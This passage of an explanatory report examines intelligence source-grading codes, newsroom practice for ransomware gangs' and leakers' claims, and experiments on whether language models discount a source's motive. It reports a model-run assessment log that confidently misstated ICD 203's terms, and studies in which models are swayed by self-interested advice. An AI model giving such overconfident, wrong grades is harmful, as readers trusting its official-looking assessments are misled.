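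The police letters mainly record how the source came to know something. A means first-hand knowledge, B second-hand but corroborated, C second-hand, D impossible to assess, and E suspected to be false. Under the guidance, corroboration must not come from the same original source. The letter scale suits witnesses better than extortion gangs. A gang knows at first hand whether it robbed a hospital, so an officer could give its claim an A even though the main worry is that it's lying. The "not reliable" mark would then be the only warning.

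### What the US directives add

American agencies follow two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Congress ordered reforms after the 11 September 2001 attacks and the October 2002 estimate in which analysts wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A paper from the US National Intelligence University (NIU) lists the Iraq estimate among those that used confidence language without explaining it.

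ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called ICD 203, sets nine standards for analysts' reports. Analysts should describe the quality of their sources, including motivation, possible bias and possible deception. They must also distinguish the information they received from their own assumptions and judgements. The directive also assigns standard terms to seven ranges of probability. For example, "unlikely" means 20–45% and "very likely" means 80–95%.

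ICD 203 separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence, which depends on how good the grounds for the judgement are. A report must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) think that agencies take this separation too far. They argue that a judgement of 99% leaves so little room for error that holding it with "low confidence" makes no sense.

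The companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), covers citation. Analysts should cite the most original source that is fit to use, so a claim from a leak site shouldn't appear under the name of the news site that copied it. When the text says "according to" a source, it should also describe that source's quality there. ICD 206 also encourages a short statement about the sources as a whole, including which ones meaningfully corroborate each other and which conflict.

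### Grading the hospital claim

Suppose the gang in the hospital example has posted about other victims before, and outsiders have caught it exaggerating several times. Its letter is D, though it would be F if this were its first post. The letter is the same for everything the gang says, so only the numbers can differ between its claims.

The hospital's statement about "an IT incident" comes from a different source and is consistent with a break-in but doesn't confirm one, so the claim of an intrusion gets a 2. The 20 sample files look plausible, but nobody outside the gang has checked them, so the claim that they are genuine gets a 3. Outsiders have nothing to check the figure of 4 million against, so it gets a 6. Another grader might reasonably give it a 4 because gangs often inflate their totals.

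Now suppose an independent researcher reaches patients named in the files, and they confirm details too recent to come from an older breach.

| Part of the claim | Before the check | After the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The gang broke in | D2 | D2 |
| The sample files are genuine | D3 | D1 |
| The gang has 4 million records | D6 | D6 |

Only one grade changes. The check also makes a break-in more probable, but that claim stays at D2 because the gang could have bought the files from another thief, and the scale has no step between "probably true" and "confirmed". In the earlier calculation, this kind of check raised belief in a theft from 50% to 93%, a large change that the grade doesn't show.

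A single grade for the whole post would be worse, because a reader who saw "D1" next to the announcement could easily take the 4 million figure as confirmed. Ten articles that only repeat the gang's figure wouldn't improve its grade of 6.

If the hospital later says it lost only 40,000 records, that statement needs its own grade. The hospital might deserve a better letter than the gang, but it benefits from a low figure. A count by a regulator's forensic team would be more convincing and could change the grade of the gang's total to D5.

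Using the made-up probabilities from earlier, an analyst following ICD 203 would write that it is "very likely" the gang stole patient data (93%) and "unlikely" that it took 4 million records (28%). In a separate sentence, the analyst would give their confidence in each judgement and the reason for it. For example, they might explain that the second judgement depends heavily on a guess about how much the gang could copy.

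### Do graders keep the two scales apart?

*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports carried ratings for both reliability and accuracy. Among those that did, 87% had the same position on both scales (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were B2.

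Some match is reasonable, because good sources are right more often. But a grade shared by three-quarters of all reports barely helps a reader choose between them. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, critics of the code, suggest that B2 may be a safe choice for the grader because it makes a report sound valuable but not overconfident.

In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course chose a different letter from the school's answer 15% of the time and a different number 49% of the time. A flow chart of simple questions didn't improve their ratings.

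Samet tested how readers interpret the grades. In two sessions held two weeks apart, 37 Army captains picked the likelier of two reports in 100 pairs with different grades, and then assigned probabilities to the grades. Only about a quarter of the captains treated the two scales as independent. Each captain's probabilities were fairly stable, but they varied widely between captains, so an officer who wrote "probably true" couldn't know what a reader would take it to mean. According to Kelly and colleagues, in about a third of cases a captain's choice between two reports either contradicted the captain's own probabilities or involved a tie. Samet suggested replacing the code with a single number for the chance that the report is true.

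The experiments by Kelly and colleagues included 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public from Canada and the United States. Participants saw combinations of grades, such as A5 or E1, without a report attached. They rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with those grades would be, and how likely they would be to use it.

The most relevant comparison for hostile sources is between A5, an improbable claim from an excellent source, and E1, a fully credible claim from an unreliable one, like the gang's sample files after the researcher checked them. Taken literally, the grades mean that E1 is far more likely to be accurate. The analysts rated E1 as only slightly more accurate, and the non-experts' ratings showed no clear difference. When asked how trustworthy the information was, both groups rated A5 higher. Readers may therefore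 let a source's reputation outweigh good evidence about the claim, even when they see both grades.

The study also casts doubt on a 2023 finding by Mandel and colleagues that people who judge the same grade twice are less consistent when it is mismatched, such as A5, than when it is matched, such as A1. Kelly and colleagues scored the errors differently and didn't find this pattern in their own data or in the older data. They call the evidence inconclusive. Their experiments are somewhat artificial, since real grades come attached to real reports, and only 62% of the analysts said they were familiar with the scales.

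### Do the American standards work better?

In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested whether people can apply ICD 203 consistently. They hired 15 people who had experience marking essays and held or were studying for a research degree, and trained them for two hours. Each rater then scored the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using eight of ICD 203's nine standards. The researchers measured agreement between raters on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything under 0.40 counts as poor.

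| Scores used | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| One rater | 0.37 |
| Average of two raters | 0.50 |
| Average of three raters | 0.61 |
| Average of all fifteen | 0.90 |

Part of the trouble was that raters applied the standard on visual information very inconsistently. Without that standard, agreement for three raters rose to 0.76. Some raters also complained that the scoring guide encouraged box-ticking, because it gave credit for putting information under separate headings even when the author had done it badly. One objected that a report could score "fair" for stating a probability with no explanation but lose marks for a mistaken explanation.

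These raters were new to the standards. Experienced assessors might agree more often, although real reports are also harder to judge. Van Gelder (2019) describes the official procedure in *the odni rating scale issues abound*. Two raters discuss and agree on an evaluation, and a third checks it. Marcoci and colleagues only averaged separate scores, so their results don't show how well that discussion works.

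Agreement among fifteen people also doesn't show that they are right. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, considers three tests of an analysis: whether it met the standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. He finds problems with all three. The experiments above are decent evidence that grades communicate poorly, but none of them compared grades with what later turned out to be true, so they don't show whether a D6 report is less likely to be true than a B2.

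Standards for written reports also can do little about what analysts leave out. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching American analysts to keep quiet.

### Motive, deception and the defenders' reply

Irwin and Mandel object that the Admiralty Code's criteria are imprecise, and the captains' scattered probabilities support that objection. A bigger problem for self-interested claims is that the letter mostly reflects past success and doesn't rate motive separately. A gang that told the truth about its last ten victims could earn a B. But it may have been truthful because a good reputation makes the eleventh victim more likely to pay, and that victim can't tell from the B whether the gang is bluffing this time.

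Intelligence services have themselves exploited the trust that a source earns through accurate reports. In June 1944 Juan Pujol, a double agent working for Britain, sent the Germans a genuine warning of the Normandy landings, timed to arrive too late to be useful. Days later he used the credibility he had gained to persuade them that the main attack would come near Calais.

Kelly and colleagues mention an alternative by Icard that would address part of the problem. It classes the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false, and describes each of the nine combinations. A dishonest source who is telling the truth therefore has its own category. But a grader would still have to judge whether the source is being dishonest, which is often what is in doubt.

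The code also has only one letter for what may be a long chain of sources. If a good newspaper quotes an automated tracker that copied the gang's leak site, grading the newspaper B is accurate but misleading. ICD 206's preference for the most original source deals with this better.

Defenders of the two-character grade can reply that critics expect too much of it. It is a quick label for a raw report, and the analyst who receives it is supposed to supply the context. The American directives already call for a written account of motive and deception. Robert Cardillo, then a senior ODNI official, argued in 2010 that ICD 203 brought rigour and made analysts accountable, and Marcoci and colleagues think this optimism may be justified when teams do the evaluating. A vague grade may plausibly be better than none, but the experiments didn't compare graded reports with ungraded ones, and Samet's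 captains rated the code only a little better than "slightly adequate".

### Using grades in AI answers

An AI system could usefully borrow the habit of judging each part of a claim separately from the source and from the other parts. It can also directly adopt the rule that a second source counts only if it is independent, and ICD 206's practice of describing a source's quality next to the claim.

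The codes themselves are a poor fit for public answers. If many professional analysts don't know the scales, a patient asking about the hospital won't know what D6 means. A chatbot also lacks the records needed to assign the letters meaningfully. An agency may deal with the same informant for years and check what he says, while a chatbot has only a handful of search results about a gang that may have recently changed its name. The accurate grade will often be F. And under ICD 206, agencies are supposed to remove sourcing information before they release a report to the public, but a chatbot's users need that information.

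Pooling raters helped in Marcoci and colleagues' study because the raters were different people, whose idiosyncrasies partly cancelled out. Averaging several runs of one model may help less, because the runs probably share more of their errors. They could agree closely without being any more accurate.

In 2010, engineers were already asking whether measures such as Google's PageRank, which ranks pages by the links they attract, could help automate source grading. But a sensational false claim can attract many links, so such a measure may give a high grade to a source whose false claims spread widely. Language models can read the claim itself, and some people now have them apply the intelligence services' grading terms.

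*R0002/2026-03-13/C001 — Assessment* (Moore, 2026) checks a claim about the wording of ICD 203. A related log, *R0052/2026-03-31/C001 — Claim Definition* (Moore, 2026), lists a prompt version, which suggests that a language model did the checking. The first log correctly notes that the claim misnames one standard. It also states with "high" confidence that "remote" is not an ICD 203 term, and calls the discrepancy "clear and unambiguous". But the directive's table lists "remote" as an alternative to "almost no chance".

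The log's overall rating of "likely (55–80%)" is also odd, because the log lists two supposed errors in the claim. In ICD 203, "likely" describes the chance that something is true, but here it seems to mean that the claim is mostly right. One personal project can't show how often models make such mistakes, but a reader who trusted the official-looking grade would have had little reason to check the directive.

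Federal News Network reports that an ODNI standard signed in December 2024 sets rules for how American agencies cite AI-generated reporting, including the output of generative systems. The standard also gives detailed instructions for describing whether a source is credible, and calls on agencies to minimise the sharing of unevaluated open-source data.

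## How do newsrooms decide what to report of a hostile source's claim?

A news story about the hospital would reach the gang, the patients and whoever is deciding whether to pay, while an intelligence report goes to only a few officials. Reporters therefore have to consider the story's effects as well as whether the claim is true. They decide whether to report the claim at all, what to include, and how to word it. Most advice on these decisions comes from working reporters and researchers who talked to them, and is based more on experience than on experiments.

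### Whether to report a gang's claim

In July 2020 the reporter Brian Krebs complained on his site, KrebsOnSecurity (2020), that news outlets and security companies were announcing ransomware attacks based on little more than the gangs' claims. They usually argued that investors and the public had a right to know because the victims were listed companies or well-known brands. Krebs replied that a story with no information from the victim, or from partners the attack may affect, looks a lot like ambulance chasing. The leak-site post behind such a story usually offers a few screenshots or documents as a teaser.

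Krebs objects to ransomware stories that add nothing to the gang's own post. He still covers attacks on companies that provide technical services to others, especially companies that have told their customers very little, and he tries to point out the failures that let attackers in.

Susan McGregor, who studies security problems affecting journalists, advises reporters to weigh the news value of each attack. According to the Columbia Data Science Institute's summary of her examples, the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, deserved coverage because "millions and millions" of people depended on it, while an attack on a site where people post their fetishes probably wouldn't deserve it. This test is sensible for a front page but serves the second site's users badly, since they could face blackmail and have more reason than most people to want the news.

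Sophos, a security company that studied how gangs deal with the press, recommends that reporters engage with gangs only if it is in the public interest or gives defenders information they can act on. It also advises against naming or crediting a gang unless the mention is purely factual and in the public interest. Few editors think their own stories fail the public-interest test, so the advice still leaves them the hard judgment of whether a story passes it.

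### Strategic silence and the tipping point

Editors sometimes hold back a story because publishing it would do harm. Donovan and boyd (2021), in *Stop the Presses?*, call this strategic silence, which they define as the use of editorial discretion for the public good. Their two cases are suicide and white violence in the United States. In an earlier talk, *Media Manipulation, Strategic Amplification, and Responsible Journalism*, boyd (2018) explained that newsrooms in the mid-20th century realised that covering the Ku Klux Klan served the people organising its rallies. Research on suicide shows that the way an outlet covers a death can affect how many people imitate it.

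The evidence on suicide reporting gives only limited support for not reporting on ransomware gangs, because the two kinds of story do harm in different ways. Reports of a suicide do harm when readers copy it, whereas a story about a gang does harm mainly by putting pressure on one victim, which may have other reasons to pay or refuse.

According to boyd, journalists were outraged by the word "silence", no matter how much she and Donovan stressed "strategic". The two now argue for "strategic amplification", meaning that editors, who already choose a few stories out of many, should consider the manipulators' aims when they choose.

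Ignoring a hostile source also fails if only some outlets do it. In 2010 Terry Jones, a Florida pastor with a tiny congregation, threatened to burn the Qur'an. Major outlets mostly ignored him at first, but bloggers and smaller outlets covered him, and he used their coverage to get into the national news. He called off the burning and attention faded, but in March 2011 he burned a Qur'an. The press covered it, and at least 12 people died in the violent protests that followed in Afghanistan.

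Zacharia, a journalist, and Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, wrote a newsroom playbook at Stanford in 2020. They compare competing newsrooms to players in a prisoner's dilemma. All the newsrooms would do better if they all took time to get the story right, but each gains by publishing first.

Whitney Phillips interviewed 50 reporters for Data & Society's *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), which advises waiting to cover a story until it reaches a tipping point, when it spreads beyond the community where it started. Coverage before then mostly helps the story spread. One former editor passes on a story if it would probably "just go away" without coverage and covering it would have no other social benefit.

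For outright falsehoods, a reporter whom Phillips interviewed adds three more questions:

- Would readers learn something useful from the debunking?
- Is there anything they could do about the falsehood?
- Is dislodging it in some places worth the risk of entrenching it in others?

If the answer to all of these is no and the story hasn't reached its tipping point, it can wait.

The claims by 0APT, the gang that invented its victims, passed these tests within days. Some of the companies on its list had reportedly begun emergency procedures, so coverage could give them information to act on. The rule fits a real theft less well, because Phillips was writing about hoaxes, memes and harassment campaigns, which depend on attention. The gang that stole the hospital's records would still have them if nobody covered the theft, though the story might well go away.

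In *Weirder Oxygen and Weirder Amplification*, Phillips (2024) argues that some outlets learned the lesson of her earlier advice "a little too well". They stopped repeating Donald Trump's most outrageous falsehoods, which kept circulating in right-wing networks, but many people outside those networks no longer knew what he was saying. Newspapers had also lost much of their power as gatekeepers, because millions of people now get their information from platforms such as TikTok.

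### What silence can hide

People whose data a gang has published need to know, and they can't count on the gang or the organization it attacked to tell them. In December 2020 the Conti gang attacked the sheriff's office of Butler County, Ohio. The following March it published more than 25,000 of the office's files but listed them under the sheriff of Brevard County, Florida. Butler County did not publicly correct the mistake. Its notice in April said that people's data was on a criminal group's website but didn't name the group, and anyone who looked for a listing under "Butler" would have found nothing. chum1ng0 (2021) worked out whose files they were by opening them, and published the answer that October in *Threat actors sometimes name the wrong victims*, on the news site DataBreaches.net.

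The reporter who runs DataBreaches.net under the name Dissent has tried to find a middle way between ignoring hostile sources' claims and simply repeating them. The site sometimes publishes transcripts of ransom negotiations. In *When the charm offensive didn’t work*, Dissent (2021) explains that it generally does so only after the talks seem to have stopped, and only if the transcripts contain news, such as a demand for $60 million from a school district or an exchange that appears to contradict a company's statement that it never negotiated.

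Gangs can also benefit from silence. In 2021, Conti threatened to publish or sell victims' data if journalists reported on negotiations in progress. Some people replied on Twitter that Conti had just shown reporters how to cut off its income. Dissent doubted that the gang would give up a chance of payment. Victims can no longer assume that a false denial will go unchallenged. Christopher Budd of Sophos points out in Computer Weekly's *How ransomware gangs use the tech media against their victims* that attackers have been willing to answer a denial with proof.

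The argument against staying silent about claims supports checking them, which takes more work than repeating them. Cyber Daily's *Richardson Sales Performance denies hacking claims* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the Qilin gang listed Richardson Sales Performance, a sales consultancy, as a victim, with its web address and a description copied from business directories. Qilin's screenshot suggested that it had instead hit Richardson Projects, a company in Sri Lanka. Dissent (2025), in *Today’s reminder not to just repeat threat actors’ claims without checking*, noticed this after the consultancy wrote in to say that it wasn't the victim.

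By then other sites had repeated the listing. Dissent complains that many bots and people routinely repeat listings, and that some call a claim "unconfirmed" when they have never tried to confirm it. Readers may then assume that someone asked the company and got no answer. Sometimes checking can't settle the matter. *When ransomware listings create confusion as to who the victim was* (Dissent, 2025) discusses three listings that pointed to more than one organisation. Dissent warns that unless the gang provides samples, it may be impossible to tell which one it attacked.

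Reporters who do have samples can compare them with older leaks. Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, which tells people whether their details appear in stolen data. In *You can't trust hackers, and other data breach verification tales*, he describes a seller who offered supposedly new customer data from JB Hi-Fi, an Australian retailer. Hunt compared it with data from a 2023 breach of Dymocks, a bookseller, and found a match. He told the seller, and the listing soon vanished.

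The same check is useful when the claim doesn't come from a criminal. In June 2025 news outlets reported a leak of 16 billion login records, citing a figure from the news site Cybernews. *No, the 16 billion credentials leak is not a new data breach* (2025), another DataBreaches.net article, reports that just four of the collections contained over 4.5 billion records from earlier breaches and leaks.

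### When the documents are real

Even when reporters confirm that stolen documents are authentic, editors still have to decide whether to publish them. American newsrooms made very different choices in 2016 and 2024.

In 2016 WikiLeaks published thousands of emails that Russian hackers had stolen from John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. News organisations covered them eagerly. Bauder (2024), in *Why The New York Times, Washington Post, and Politico won’t print leaked emails*, recalls that the BBC promised "18 revelations" and Vox wrote about Podesta's advice on making risotto. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who wrote a book about the hacking, told Bauder that some outlets made the material sound more damaging to Clinton than it was.

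The New York Times later described news organisations that year as "a de facto instrument of Russian intelligence". Sullivan (2019), in *How should journalists report on data hacks?*, asked editors what they had learned. Dean Baquet of the Times said reporters should work as hard on a leak's source and motive as on its contents, but he didn't regret publishing. Martin Baron of the Washington Post said his paper had been selective and had repeatedly told readers that US officials blamed Russia. BuzzFeed News changed its rules to treat the hacker's intention as "a major part of the story".

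In July 2024 someone calling himself Robert began emailing Politico internal documents from Donald Trump's campaign, including a 271-page file on JD Vance's potential weaknesses as a running mate. The Times and the Post received material too. Two people confirmed to Politico and to the Post that the documents were genuine. The campaign blamed Iran, and US authorities later did too. By mid-August all three outlets had reported on the apparent hack and described the documents in broad terms, but none had published their contents. A Politico spokesman said the documents' origins were more newsworthy than what was in them.

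Thomas Rid, a scholar of cybersecurity, agreed with that reasoning. Jamieson also approved of the decision, but on the grounds that the outlets couldn't be sure who the source was and it could have been the Trump campaign itself. Jesse Eisinger of the investigative outlet ProPublica thought the outlets had "overlearned the lesson of 2016". Vance's past statements were already public, but the file could have shown which ones worried the campaign most.

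A former Politico reporter argues in The Bulwark's *Case for publishing the hacked Trump documents* that editors should consider only whether the material is true and newsworthy. In 2016 he had co-written a Politico story based on hacked Democratic research, and he found it hard to see why the standard had changed. He also recalls that in 2020 Politico wrote almost nothing about Hunter Biden's laptop, which was real, except to associate it with Russian disinformation. He thinks editors who withhold genuine documents should tell readers why.

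The laptop is a good warning. An editor's theory about who is behind a leak needs evidence as much as the leak does. But truth and news value don't deal with selection. If a leaker releases one party's secrets and keeps the other's, every story can be accurate while the coverage as a whole misleads. In 2024 the FBI was investigating attempts to hack both campaigns, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Why newsrooms haven’t published leaked Trump campaign documents* (2024), yet the documents that reporters received came from only one. (The other attempt may simply have failed.)

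The charge of inconsistency is weaker than it looks, because anyone could read the Podesta emails on WikiLeaks whether or not newspapers reported on them. In 2024 newsrooms received the material privately, so a few editors could keep it from the public, at least for a while, by not publishing it.

In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Responsibly Report on Hacks and Disinformation*, Zacharia and Grotto say that newsrooms should often publish newsworthy material of this kind, and that the question is how to report it rather than whether to. They ask journalists to abandon what they call the Pentagon Papers principle, under which reporters publish whatever is authentic and newsworthy and treat how it reached them as secondary. The name refers to the secret history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked in 1971.

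Under the playbook, reporters explain near the top of a story who leaked the material and why, and they cover the leaking operation as prominently as the documents. If they don't know the source, they say so and explain why that matters. Editors also write a standard sentence about the leaker's motive and include it in every follow-up, so that readers still get the context after the first day. The sample for 2016 begins "These emails were hacked by Russian operatives to undermine Hillary Clinton’s campaign". If the evidence for such a sentence is weak, every story could repeat the same error.

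Some newsrooms took the advice seriously. Baron linked to the playbook in a memo to Post staff shortly before the 2020 election, according to Stanford Journalism's *Stanford playbook outlines how journalists can avoid spreading disinformation*.

### Wording the claim

The easiest way to report a disputed claim is to quote each side without assessing either. A newsroom might write, "The gang says it took 4 million records, and the hospital says it is investigating an IT incident." This is accurate, but it doesn't help readers decide which of two interested parties to believe. Critics call this he-said-she-said reporting.

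One reporter told Phillips that she and many colleagues use phrases such as "critics say" to hint that a claim is false without saying so. She conceded that this can make a falsehood sound plausible and a fact sound like an opinion. That criticism applies when a reporter knows which side is right or could find out. If nobody outside the gang knows how many records it has, the reporter shouldn't pick a side, but can still tell readers what evidence each side has shown.

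The linguist George Lakoff proposed the "truth sandwich" for claims that a reporter knows to be false. The story opens with the truth, briefly reports the false claim, and then returns to the truth, so someone who reads only the headline and the first line still learns the truth. A story about 0APT could open by saying that the gang made up its victims, then mention that its list included a certain company, and end with that company's finding that nobody had broken in.

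The method is harder to use for the hospital, where the truth is still unknown. A reporter can put established facts around the claim instead:

> The hospital group has confirmed an IT incident but has not said whether anyone took patient data. A gang says it took 4 million records. It has published 20 files, which nobody independent has checked, and has shown nothing to support the total.

The opening of this version comes from the hospital, which also has an interest in how the story sounds, so the reporter has to add what the hospital left out.

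Journalists can also help a hostile source by repeating its vocabulary. After mass shootings, conspiracy theorists called the witnesses "crisis actors", and boyd argues that they wanted journalists to deny it. The denials led curious readers to search for the phrase and find material the conspiracy theorists had already posted. Such a phrase creates a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that a search returns mostly unreliable ones. She compares printing a hate group's recruiting term to handing readers a "digital calling card".

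A gang's name can work similarly, since gangs cite their press coverage to look dangerous. But leaving the name out has a downside, as it did for people in Butler County who wanted to find their data. A reporter could keep the name out of the headline and give it further down, next to the gang's record of exaggeration.

A gang's euphemisms are easier for reporters to drop. Krebs noted with disgust that some gangs call their victims "clients", and the Cl0p gang has called itself a "penetration testing service", as if the victims had hired it to test their defences. Phillips advises reporters to name the behaviour instead. For the hospital, that means writing that criminals are threatening to publish patients' records unless someone pays them.

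A countdown lets a gang make news several times without producing any new evidence. In June 2022 LockBit said it had hacked Mandiant, a large security company, and started a countdown. Mandiant said it saw no evidence of a breach. According to NCJA's *Ransomware companies use journalists to pressure their targets*, when the time ran out LockBit posted a statement attacking Mandiant's research into the gang instead of any stolen files. A deadline is worth reporting if patients can do something before it passes, but otherwise it mostly adds suspense.

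Zacharia and Grotto also advise against linking to disinformation. Reporters can describe it and explain why they aren't linking. If they must link, they can use a "no-follow" link, which signals to search engines that the link isn't an endorsement of the page's quality.

### Which rules work for a chatbot?

The tipping point matters much less when a user asks about a claim by name. boyd recalls Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 distinction between tobacco advertisements on billboards, which people can hardly avoid seeing, and those in magazines, which they choose to open. Answering a question about a claim the user raised is closer to the magazine advertisement, while bringing up the gang unprompted is closer to the billboard.

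McGregor's test also needs adjusting, because a newspaper has to ask whether the attack matters to its readers in general, while a chatbot is answering one person. A theft that affects 300 people isn't national news, but one of them may be asking the chatbot about it.

The rule about contacting the victim transfers worst to chatbots. A chatbot can't telephone the hospital, and it usually can't open the gang's files or compare them with old breaches as Hunt does. If it writes "unconfirmed", it does what Dissent complains about. It can instead report who else has checked and what they found, for instance that a local paper asked the hospital about patient data and the hospital declined to comment. If no page it found mentions a check, it can tell the user that.

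A chatbot can also look for mismatches. Qilin's listing named one Richardson, while its screenshot pointed to another. Noticing this didn't require a phone call, but a chatbot would need a page that described both the listing and the screenshot. Bot-written pages that repeat the wrong name may outnumber the one that corrects it.

Reporters can also wait. Zacharia and Grotto suggest that after a big leak, newsrooms should tell readers they know about it and are still working out where it came from. A chatbot has to answer within seconds and usually won't come back with a correction, so the most it can do is give the date of its information and say which questions were still open.

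A chatbot will find it difficult to avoid a claimant's vocabulary when the user has already used it, and pretending not to recognise a gang's name would only confuse them. The risk is then that the chatbot searches for the gang's slogan, ends up in the same data void as a curious reader, and writes its answer from what it finds there. A search for the hospital's name and the date of the incident is more likely to turn up independent reporting.

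The standard sentence about a source's motive may be the most useful newsroom practice for a chatbot to borrow. Suppose a patient asks what happened, and the chatbot correctly says that a gang claims to have taken 4 million records. Two questions later the patient asks, "So are my records among the 4 million?" The attribution is now several paragraphs back, and a plain yes or no would accept the gang's number. A reporter following the playbook would repeat whose figure it is and what the gang wants from it, and a chatbot can do the same.

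## Do AI models notice a source's motive and discount for it?

A chatbot can remind a patient what the gang wants only if its model takes the gang's interests into account. Wu and colleagues ran three experiments on whether models consider a source's interests, the last with real adverts. Their benchmark was the formula from Oktar's model of vigilance. The ten models they tested were released between May 2024 and March 2025, so the results describe systems roughly two years old.

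### Advice and spied answers

The simplest test is whether a model treats a message meant to influence it differently from information that isn't. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet play a game in which two players, both run by the same model, estimate how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contains. The second player sees a more cluttered picture with the same answer, makes a guess, and then sees a number from the first player. In some rounds the number is advice, which the rules allow to be dishonest. In others it is the first player's actual answer, which the second player has spied on.

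Both models moved their guesses further towards spied answers than towards advice, as people do, and further when the players shared the winnings than when they competed. Asking the models to reason in writing before revising their guesses made them easier to influence. In three of the four combinations of model and message, they moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number. People in the original version of the game moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards spied answers.

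### Sixteen speakers with known incentives

The second experiment copied Oktar's study of credit cards, houses and medicines. In the credit card version, a romantic partner, close friend, neighbour or stranger recommended a card and stood to earn $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the listener signed up. For each of the 16 combinations, the models rated the quality of the offer from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, they rated how much the speaker cared about the listener and how much the bonus would matter to the speaker.

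Wu and colleagues put each model's ratings of care and bonus into the formula and correlated the result with the same model's ratings of the offer. The correlation measures how closely a model's opinion of the offer follows from its own opinion of the speaker. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no relationship.

| Model | Correlation with the formula | Correlation with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
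| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (small) | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2-3B (small) | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3-4B (small) | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The large models without built-in reasoning did well. DeepSeek-R1's low average combines very different results from two roles. The correlation was 0.79 when the prompt cast the model as the person receiving the recommendation, but −0.14 when a user asked it for help with a recommendation, which is a chatbot's usual job. All three reasoning models were among the first of their kind, so current ones may not share this weakness.

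The 0.91 correlation shows that GPT-4o gives more weight to the right speakers, but it could still give all of them too much. If a model rated every offer 20 points too high, its correlation wouldn't change.

### Real adverts

In the third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 random sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the brand and product names. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B read the transcripts and rated the product, the value of the deal to the channel, and the channel's concern for its viewers. This time the correlations with the formula ranged from −0.01 to 0.19.

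The researchers then added a sentence asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". The correlation rose in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the rise was statistically significant in eight. The largest rise was from −0.01 to 0.31, for GPT-4o answering a user directly, which is still far below the model's 0.91 in the credit card test.

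Long transcripts seemed to make things worse. With the added sentence, the correlation was higher for the shortest quarter of transcripts than for the longest quarter in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the other two, both correlations were effectively zero.

These low correlations don't show that the adverts misled the models. Every channel had a sponsor, so incentives probably varied less than in a test where they ranged from $0 to $1,000, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation. The transcripts also contained product information that a sensible reader would use but the formula ignores. The experiment didn't include people, who might have done no better. But none of this explains why a single sentence about motives helped. The models apparently could have taken the channel's incentives into account more than they did.

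### Why a stated puzzle is easier than a web page

In the credit card test, the prompt identifies the speaker and gives the size of the bonus, and the only question is about the offer. All 16 speakers appear in one conversation, so the model can see the bonus change between questions while everything else stays the same, and it hardly needs to work out that the bonus matters.

A chatbot answering a question about the hospital gets no such help. It may be reading an automated tracker that never mentions a ransom. It has to recognise that the figure of 4 million came from the gang, work out what the gang gains if people believe it, and take that into account when answering a question about something else. A model could manage any of these steps and fail at the next.

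Models often struggle with the last step in tests of whether they can reason about other people's minds. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,147 short stories in which somebody lacks an important piece of information, such as a shopper who picks up a can of crisps without knowing they are mouldy. Frontier models were right more than 95% of the time about whether the character knew. But when the question was what the character would do next, such as pay for the crisps or report the mould, the accuracy of most large models, including GPT-5, fell by at least 30%.

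*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found an even larger gap in Llama-3.1-8B, a small 2024 model. The model answered 99.4% of the questions about knowledge correctly but only 28.9% of those about behaviour, where guessing would give 50%. Reminding it of what the character knew raised the behaviour score to 63.2%, much as a reminder about incentives helped with the adverts. On two other benchmarks, the gap was small or reversed. These tests are about knowledge rather than motives, so they show only that a model can answer a direct question correctly and then fail to use its answer.

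Models may also fail to consider a hostile motive. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave Gemma 4 12B, a recent open-weight model, a story about an employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers. The model completed a sentence about why the employee reported them or kept quiet. It mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in at most 1% of answers, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% for people, depending on what the employee did. When the story included a grudge, the model mentioned such a wish in 55% to 93% of answers.

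Measurements of the model's internal activity suggest that it never formed the suspicion, rather than forming it and leaving it out of its answer. Four recent Claude models, tested only on rating scales, also rated a whistleblower as less malicious than people did. The whistleblower was a fictional employee, so nobody can say whose ratings were right, and people may be too cynical. The finding is more worrying for leakers than for gangs that demand a ransom, because a ransom demand makes the motive obvious, while reports of a leak often omit the leaker's grudges and sponsors.

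### Agents that follow advice they can see is bad

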